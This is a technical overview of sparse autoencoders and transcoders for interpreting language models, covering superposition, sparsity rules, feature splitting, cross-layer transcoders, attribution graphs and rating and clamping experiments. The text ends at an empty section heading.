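# Sparse Autoencoder and Transcoder Features as a Basis for Language Models, and the Problems of Splitting and Density

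## What a feature is and how a sparse autoencoder finds one

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. That activity consists of long vectors of unlabelled numbers, and the autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then read the texts for which the autoencoder uses a given direction and try to work out what that direction represents. A related method, the transcoder, does the same for a step of the model's computation instead of a single vector. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its output, and both depend on the assumption that a model's activity breaks down into pieces that people can understand one at a time.

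The pieces that researchers are looking for are called features. A feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check a result against.

### From neurons to superposition

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block, the MLP, adds the result of a computation at the token itself:

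$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h'), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$$

The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1)$ are the MLP's neurons. Because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate of its input separately, the neurons are distinguished axes and an obvious place to look for meaning. The residual stream has no such axes, since rotating its coordinates, along with the weights that read from and write to it, doesn't change the computation.

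Neurons turned out to be poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they can learn little from its activity about what the model has picked up in the text.

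The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Because the directions overlap, reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference stays small as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input.

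*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the two are stored as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The positive part of $h$ gives the first feature, and the positive part of $-h$ gives the second. This readout fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently, that happens on one input in ten thousand, and the readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore needs both sparse features and a nonlinear step to clean up the interference.

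Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues show that training can also favour a polysemantic neuron without superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the model's loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on the first and second, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition, so the success of those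 methods does not confirm the hypothesis that motivated them.

### The autoencoder

If the hypothesis is roughly right, an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, and we need to find which directions exist and which are active on each token. Bricken and colleagues note that this looks impossible at first, because it means recovering a long vector (one entry per feature) from a short one (one entry per dimension). Sparsity makes it feasible, because very few of the long vectors that could have produced the short one have almost all their entries at zero. Recovering such a sparse vector is the problem of compressed sensing, and finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so it is impractical at scale.

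A sparse autoencoder settles for an approximation. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, it computes a code $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$, and then rebuilds the vector from the code. In the form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

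The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores how well $x$ matches some pattern, and the activation function $\sigma$ turns most of the scores into zeros. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code, plus a constant. A latent is one entry of the code, together with the encoder row that activates it and the decoder direction it scales. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", but a latent is part of the autoencoder, and researchers have to test whether it matches a feature of the model.

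Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, the penalty $S$ rewards codes with few active latents, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Many versions add an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. Training uses no labels, and the loss does not depend on what the later layers do with $x$. Bricken and colleagues count this independence from later layers as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check.

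*Towards Monosemanticity* gives two reasons for using a sparse autoencoder instead of a stronger algorithm for the same problem. First, an autoencoder can be trained on very large datasets, in this case 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Second, a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is less likely to do this because its encoder has only one linear map and one simple nonlinearity, which gives it about the same power as an MLP layer.

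### Four ways to make a code sparse

Versions of the method differ most in their activation function, which affects how many latents fire on a token and how strongly.

The original version uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and adds a penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activations. The aim is to reduce the number of nonzero activations, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. The L1 norm does have a slope, but penalizing it also reduces the size of every active latent's activation, an effect known as shrinkage. For example, if a single latent's right activation is $a$, the loss $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$ rather than at $f = a$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) measured shrinkage by keeping the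 same latents active and solving again for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU autoencoders, the new activations were larger on average. The L1 penalty can also be halved without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the activations and doubling all the decoder directions. Researchers prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one.

TopK drops the penalty. On each token it keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly and no penalty shrinks their sizes. When Gao and colleagues repeated their test on TopK autoencoders, the sizes showed no upward bias. They concede that using exactly $k$ latents on every token is probably not ideal, since some tokens carry more information than others.

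*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token rather than the number for each token. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores in the whole batch. In the paper's experiments, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with few active latents were the start-of-text marker, which carries almost no information. After training, BatchTopK replaces the ranking with a single fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest scores it kept, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

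JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A score below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate this with a latent whose score is high when its feature is present and low, but not reliably negative, when the feature is absent. With plain ReLU, the low positive scores pass through, so the latent fires even when its feature is absent. Lowering the encoder's constant term removes these scores but also reduces every genuine activation. A threshold separates whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found a way to estimate how the average loss responds to a shift in the threshold, which allows the penalty to be the true count of active latents. However, the researcher cannot set that count directly and has to search for the value of $\lambda$ that produces it.

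To see the difference, suppose a batch has two tokens and a dictionary has four latents, with raw scores of 5, 3, 0.4 and −1 on the first token and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −2 on the second.

| Activation function | Code for the first token | Code for the second token | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 3, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 3 and 3 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 |
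| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 1 |

The table holds the raw scores fixed. In a real ReLU autoencoder the L1 penalty would have lowered them during training.

Different groups' comparisons favor different rules. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU matched or beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat both on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK rebuilt the vectors better than JumpReLU at every sparsity setting, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest. Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably carry over to practical tasks. They say the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline. Google's public dictionaries for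 Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use JumpReLU, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout.

### Width, L0 and density

The width of a trained dictionary is its number of latents, $m$. Bricken and colleagues used widths from 512 to 131,072 on their small model, and Gao and colleagues reached 16 million on GPT-4. The number of usable latents is smaller than the width because some latents die during training, meaning they never fire again. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without precautions, and 7% in their largest run with precautions.

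L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A latent's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it is active on more than about 10% of tokens.

The densities of all the latents add up to L0, so the average density is L0 divided by width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of different widths on GPT-2 Small. The narrowest has 768 latents and an L0 of 35, so the average latent is active on 4.6% of tokens. The widest has 98,304 latents and an L0 of 44, for an average of 0.045%. L0 changed little while the width grew 128-fold, so the average latent became about a hundred times rarer, and the wider dictionary has to describe the same text with more specialised latents.

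Averages can obscure the few latents that fire very often, though. In dictionaries with 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% (about 80 latents) fired on more than a tenth of tokens. Each of these adds at least 0.1 to L0, so 80 of them would account for at least eight of the latents active on an average token.

### In what sense the dictionary is a basis

Bricken and colleagues call the set of feature directions an "overcomplete linear basis", and the phrase needs some care. In linear algebra a basis is a set of directions in which every vector has exactly one code. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions cannot have that property. If its directions span the space, every vector has infinitely many codes, and nothing in linear algebra ranks one above another. (A trained dictionary also falls short in the other direction, since it rebuilds vectors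 only approximately. When Gao and colleagues fed the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder back into GPT-4, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.)

Sparsity selects one code from the many that can rebuild the same vector. For example, the vector (1, 1) can be built from three directions in the plane: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The code (1, 1, 0) uses the first two directions once each, while (0, 0, √2) uses only the diagonal. Both rebuild the vector exactly, and so does every mixture (1 − t, 1 − t, t√2) for t between 0 and 1. Of these codes, (0, 0, √2) is the sparsest because it has only one nonzero entry.

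The first code has two active latents and an L1 norm of 2. The diagonal code has one active latent and an L1 norm of √2, about 1.41. The mixtures have three active latents and an L1 norm that falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as t grows. So a penalty on the count and a penalty on the L1 norm are both lowest for the diagonal code.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the language model uses the vector. Later layers might read the two coordinates separately, one for colour and the other for shape, so that (1, 1) represents a blue square, or they might treat the diagonal as a single feature. The loss for each code is the same in both cases, so the same code has the lowest loss. Researchers call it composition when a latent stands for a combination that could have been represented as separate parts.

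A wider dictionary has more room to give single latents to combinations of features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can give one to each colour and one to each shape, so every coloured shape activates two latents. A dictionary with nine can give one to each combination, so every coloured shape activates only one. The wider dictionary is sparser and reconstructs just as well, but it no longer has a latent for "blue" or "square", even if colour and shape vary independently in the data. A narrow dictionary has some protection against this, because using a latent for a rare combination leaves one fewer for something more common.

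Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could give every possible activation vector its own direction. It would have perfect reconstruction and the best possible sparsity, but we would learn nothing from it about the model's structure. Good reconstruction and sparsity, the two quantities that training optimises, therefore don't prove that the units are the right ones.

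### What a canonical set of units would be

Leask and colleagues give three conditions for the right set of units, which they call canonical. The set must be unique, meaning that there is no alternative set; complete, meaning that it leaves out no feature that an account of the model needs; and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. In the example of the plane, the diagonal is not atomic if the model handles colour and shape separately. If the model handles them together, the two axes are incomplete.

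A dictionary could be useful without meeting this standard. Bricken and colleagues ask only that people can interpret when each latent fires and how it affects later computation, and that the latents together account for a good part of what the layer does. They leave open whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Several different dictionaries could meet their three conditions. This may not be a problem for someone who wants a detector for one topic, but it is a serious one for anyone who wants to identify the model's own parts.

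Three observations about trained dictionaries bear on the stronger claim. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones, so the list of units depends on a width the researcher chose. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on certain inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may not activate on "short". Finally, some latents are dense, meaning they activate on a large share of inputs. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that features are rare, which made it possible to recover a code.

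## Transcoders and the circuits traced with them

A sparse autoencoder decomposes the vector at a single point in the model. To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how the latents at one layer produce the latents at a later one. They call such a chain of connected parts a circuit. The MLPs make circuits hard to trace with sparse autoencoders.

### The MLP between two latents

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains the difficulty with a hypothetical example. One autoencoder, placed before an MLP, has a latent for Polish surnames, and another, placed after the MLP, has a latent that fires on the same text. A researcher can remove the surname latent on that text and find that the later latent stops firing. But this doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the surname latent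 fires on other texts where the later one doesn't.

The neurons between latents cause the difficulty, because their nonlinearity makes the strength of a connection depend on the input. For example, a ReLU neuron might have a constant term of −2 and receive 1 from the surname latent. If the rest of the residual stream adds 3, the neuron's activation is 2, and removing the latent lowers it to 1. If the rest adds nothing, the neuron is off with or without the latent. The connection therefore has a strength of 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. In practice, an autoencoder's direction usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

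The usual measure of a connection is the earlier latent's activation $a_i$ times the rate at which the later activation $a_j$ responds to it. With $y$ for the MLP's output, that is

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i} = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

Both $a_i$ and $\partial y/\partial a_i$ change with the input. A researcher can average the result over many texts, but the average does not describe any particular text.

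### Replacing the MLP

A transcoder gets around the neurons by learning a substitute for the whole MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder as a ReLU autoencoder, but it receives the MLP's input $x$ and has to predict the MLP's output. If $a(x)$ is its code and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is its prediction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a(x) \rVert_1$$

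A transcoder's loss differs from the autoencoder's only in its target. Shi and colleagues describe this as reconstructing a sublayer's computation instead of activations. A latent's encoder row matches a pattern in the MLP's input, and its decoder column is a direction in the MLP's output. The transcoder is wider than the original MLP and has few latents active at once, whereas most of the MLP's neurons are active. Others had already proposed training such a network, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore it in detail and to build a circuit analysis method on it.

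### Attribution from one latent to another

When a latent $j$ in a late layer is active, its activation is $e_j \cdot x$ plus a constant, where $e_j$ is the latent's encoder row and $x$ is the residual stream at that token.

The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that the model starts from) and the outputs of all earlier blocks. The dot product of $e_j$ with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so an earlier MLP with input $x'$ contributes exactly $e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x')$. If that MLP's transcoder is accurate, we can put the transcoder's output in its place. Writing $d_i$ for the decoder column of latent $i$ and leaving out the constant, we get

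$$e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x') \;\approx\; e_j \cdot \sum_i a_i(x')\,d_i \;=\; \sum_i a_i(x')\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Each term of the last sum is the attribution from one earlier latent $i$ to $j$. The factor $a_i(x')$ depends on the input, while $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the transcoders' weights and so is the same for every text.

For example, let two earlier latents have decoder columns $d_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $d_2 = (0.8,\ -0.6)$, and let the later latent have encoder row $e_j = (1,\ 0.5)$ and a constant term of −2. The fixed connection strengths are 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 for the first latent and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for the second. If nothing else writes to the residual stream, three texts might give these results:

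| | Activations of latents 1 and 2 | Attributions to the later latent | Activation of the later latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Text B | 1 and 6 | 1 and 3 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Text C | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, since 1 − 2 is negative |

The later latent fires equally strongly on texts A and B, but for different reasons. On text C it does not fire, even though the first latent is active. The two connection strengths and the constant term explain all three cases, which the experiment on a single text could not.

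The same idea shows which tokens directly activate a latent. Multiplying $e_j$ by each token's embedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and Dunefsky and colleagues call these scores a de-embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the researchers could identify it as a surname latent without running the model on any text.

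The derivation covers only the direct route between two latents at the same token, but information also moves between tokens through attention heads. Each head multiplies what it copies from another token by a fixed matrix and by an attention score, which depends nonlinearly on both tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues hold the scores constant at their values from the run under study. This lets them attribute what a head copied, but not explain why it attended to that token. Normalisation is a smaller omission. Before each block, the model rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the whole vector, and they treat this amount as a constant measured on the input. The formula also leaves out the transcoder's own error.

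The circuit-tracing method starts from one latent, computes the attribution of every earlier component to it, keeps the components with the largest attributions, and repeats the procedure from each of them. It then merges the remaining paths into one graph.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and two models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In each test they replaced one MLP's output with the output of a transcoder or autoencoder and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. At equal sparsity the transcoders did as well as the autoencoders or better, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger models. However, they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both methods, so better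 tuning might have helped the autoencoders. In a blind rating of 50 latents of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents interpretable.

They also ran nine blind case studies to test whether circuits reveal anything a researcher doesn't already know. In each, they picked a random latent from the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small and tried to infer what it responds to from attributions and de-embeddings alone, without seeing any text. For one latent, the paths from the current token led to first-layer latents for semicolons, and the paths from earlier tokens led to latents for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. The researchers guessed that the latent fires on semicolons in academic citations, and its top-activating examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

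They count five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One of the successes was a correct guess that the latent is largely uninterpretable. In one of the failures, they concluded that a latent was specific to biology when it represented scientific subjects in general.

Another case exposed an error in the transcoders themselves. A latent for the word "caught" activated at 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". Replacing all the earlier MLPs with transcoders changed these activations to 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders had lost much of the original model's distinction between the two uses of the word.

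The longest study by Dunefsky and colleagues concerns a known circuit in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model predicts a two-digit number above 37, and earlier work had traced this to the MLP in layer 10. They ran 100 prompts of this form and ranked that layer's transcoder latents by how much their activations varied. The top three respond to start years in certain ranges and raise the probability of later years. When they kept fewer than 24 of the top latents and set the rest to zero, the model did better at the task than when they kept the same number of neurons. The 24th latent raised the probability of every year about equally, and adding it made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP, so the few readable latents describe most of this computation but not all of it.

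### Skip paths and cross-layer transcoders

Researchers have since changed the architecture in several ways. One change adds a linear skip path, a matrix that maps the MLP's input straight to the predicted output:

$$\mathrm{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The skip matrix can model whatever part of the MLP's behaviour is close to linear, and the sparsity penalty doesn't apply to it, so the latents only have to model the rest. Attribution works as before. If the output of an earlier latent $i$ passes through the skip path of an MLP on its way to latent $j$, the contribution is $a_i\,(e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)$, which is again an activation times a fixed number. But no latent represents what the skip path carries, so that part of the route has nothing to label.

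A cross-layer transcoder addresses the separate problem of duplication. If every layer has its own transcoder, a property that persists through the model gets a new latent in each layer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen. With one transcoder per layer, the graph for this prompt contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next.

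In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one. Every MLP output is then rebuilt from the latents of its own layer and of all earlier layers:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

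Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on each latent's activation multiplied by the length of its decoders. The penalty levels off for large values, which makes it closer than the L1 norm to a count of active latents. On the Copenhagen prompt, the chain collapsed into latents at layer 1.

The shorter chain is easier to read but may also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues point out that in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and they then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph does not show it.

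### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million latents, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. They first use a trained transcoder to build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's reconstructions replace all the MLP outputs and attention runs as usual. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model gets right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens.

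The replacement model agrees with the original on only half of the prompts, which is not enough to explain any particular one. Each prompt therefore gets its own local replacement model, which holds attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at the values the original model produced on that prompt. It also adds the exact difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every token and layer. With these corrections, the local model reproduces the original's output exactly. A poor transcoder would also yield an exact match, because the corrections supply whatever is missing, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

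The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the latents active at each token, the token embeddings, the error corrections and the candidate output tokens. An edge from latent $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to latent $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\,J_{\ell}\,e_t$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the decoder of $s$ for layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ sums every linear route, through the residual stream or the frozen attention heads, from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads. This edge weight is Dunefsky and colleagues' attribution with more routes included. Because the routes between latents are all linear, the edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold.

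A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node sum to one. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting matrix, then $\hat{A}^2$ holds the influence along two-step paths, $\hat{A}^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

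They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most influential edges between those nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They label the remaining latents based on the texts that activate them, and manually group those that play the same role.

One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed latents that promote the right letter in the right position, and these feed latents that promote "DAG". The researchers tested the graph by flipping the sign of each group of latents' activations in the original model. Flipping either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" latents weakened the latents for an output starting with "DA", as the graph predicts.

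Broader tests gave mixed results. One latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second latent when the first was removed. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. They call their validation of individual circuits very coarse, partly because they usually report the layer at which an intervention had the largest effect.

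Freezing the attention patterns leaves a larger gap. "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect its main effect is on where the model attends. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out why the model attended to that word, which is that "Aunt" came before it. The interventions on the acronym prompt can't detect such omissions because they also held attention fixed.

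Cross-layer transcoders also have connection strengths that don't depend on the input, but Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to use on their own. With millions of directions in one residual stream, nearly every pair of latents has a nonzero dot product, including pairs that never fire on the same text. A latent that promotes the names of games had many of its strongest connections to apparently unrelated latents. Weighting each connection by how often the two latents fire together removed many of these unrelated connections. But this weighting depends on the choice of texts and misses inhibition, since a latent that reliably suppresses another never fires alongside it.

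### One sparsity budget for all layers

Error nodes limit every attribution graph because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence they account for. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the token embeddings. On one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues show, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement and per-layer transcoders 0.37, while their completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78.

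More accurate transcoders should leave less to the error nodes, but training them takes a lot of compute. A cross-layer transcoder for a 36-layer model needs 666 decoder matrices instead of 36. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used their open-source library, *CLT-Forge*, to train about a million latents on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

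*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools the latents of all layers and keeps the $K$ highest-scoring ones for each token. Applying TopK to each layer separately would instead give every layer the same number of active latents, even though middle layers are much harder to reconstruct. A latent's score is its activation times the combined length of its decoders, which measures how much it would write in total. Because the method selects latents within a single token, it needs no separate threshold after training, unlike BatchTopK.

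One comparison of four activation rules used Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model, with 32,768 latents per layer. The graph scores came from 100 prompts.

| Activation rule | Active latents per token, all layers | Variance left unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
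| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The cleanest comparison is with TopK in each layer, which uses the same number of latents. Sharing the budget across layers lowered the unexplained variance by only about half a percentage point but raised the replacement score by 0.04. An equal split would give each layer 10 latents, but layer 16 received 14 on average and the last layer fewer than one. As a result, reconstruction was worse in the last nine layers and better in the other 27. The larger gap to JumpReLU is harder to interpret because the JumpReLU run missed its target of 360 active latents and ended with 41% of its latents dead, compared with about 3% for Cross-Layer TopK. Zhuo and colleagues also report that JumpReLU is sensitive to the size of its penalty.

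A fixed number of active latents also simplifies training, because the decoder can process only those latents. Zhuo and colleagues measured a 2.9-fold speedup per training step, but this includes a 1.9-fold speedup from dividing the decoder differently among the GPUs, before skipping any inactive latents. Draye and colleagues skip inactive latents with JumpReLU too, but their library has to monitor the number of active latents and switch methods once it is low enough.

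## Interpretability ratings, interventions and random baselines

Researchers who use latents as units cite how interpretable their firing patterns are and how changing a latent's value affects the model's output. Most of this evidence compares latents with neurons, and latents usually do much better. Their advantage was much smaller in later studies that compared them with dictionaries trained on random models and dictionaries with random parts.

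### Ratings by people and by language models

In the one-layer study by Bricken and colleagues, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. His score reflected his confidence in an explanation, how well it fitted the activating texts and the tokens that the unit promotes, and how specific it was. Because many polysemantic neurons look coherent to someone who reads only the texts that activate them most strongly, the researchers divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals by strength and drew examples from all of them. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis about what the unit represents. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

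Hand rating is slow, so they also automated it. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read texts that activate a unit, wrote an explanation, and then used only the explanation to predict the unit's activations on new tokens. Its predictions were better for latents than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same explanation to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. It averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

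The second test is more informative because the autoencoder's training did not use the later layers. However, the study's only human rater was one of its authors, weak activations fitted the explanations less well than strong ones, and the ratings excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they never or almost never fired.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the latents were dead. A larger Claude model explained and predicted the activations of 100 random latents significantly better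 than those of 100 random neurons.

They also asked whether a concept is reliably present when its latent fires. For four latents they had picked for their simple interpretations, nearly all the strong activations fitted the interpretation, and the weak ones fitted less well. A latent that fires only on text about bridges may still miss most such text, but it was harder to test whether a latent fires whenever its concept is present, because they had no unbiased way of producing text about a concept.

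### Changing a latent's value

Templeton and colleagues then clamped individual latents, meaning that they fixed them at artificial values while the model ran. When they clamped a latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent fires on errors in code. Clamping it to a high value on correct code led the model to output an invented error message, and clamping it to a negative value on code with an error led the model to predict the result the code would have given without the error. With a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on the prompt's details.

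These experiments support the explanations because the researchers worked out each explanation from texts where the latent fires, then tested it on prompts where the latent doesn't. However, the examples were selected, so they don't give a success rate for latents in general, and ten times the highest normal value is far outside what the model encounters on ordinary text.

There is also a limit to what clamping can reveal about units. The decoder is linear, so moving latent $i$ from its activation $f_i$ to a chosen value $c$ changes the reconstructed vector by

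$$\Delta\hat{x} = (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. Clamping therefore amounts to adding a multiple of one direction and seeing what the later layers do with it. Suppose a model handles colour and shape separately, and a dictionary has a single latent for blue squares. Raising that latent adds some "blue" and some "square", and the model will talk about blue squares. The latent passes the test even though the model has no such unit.

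### Scoring transcoders against autoencoders

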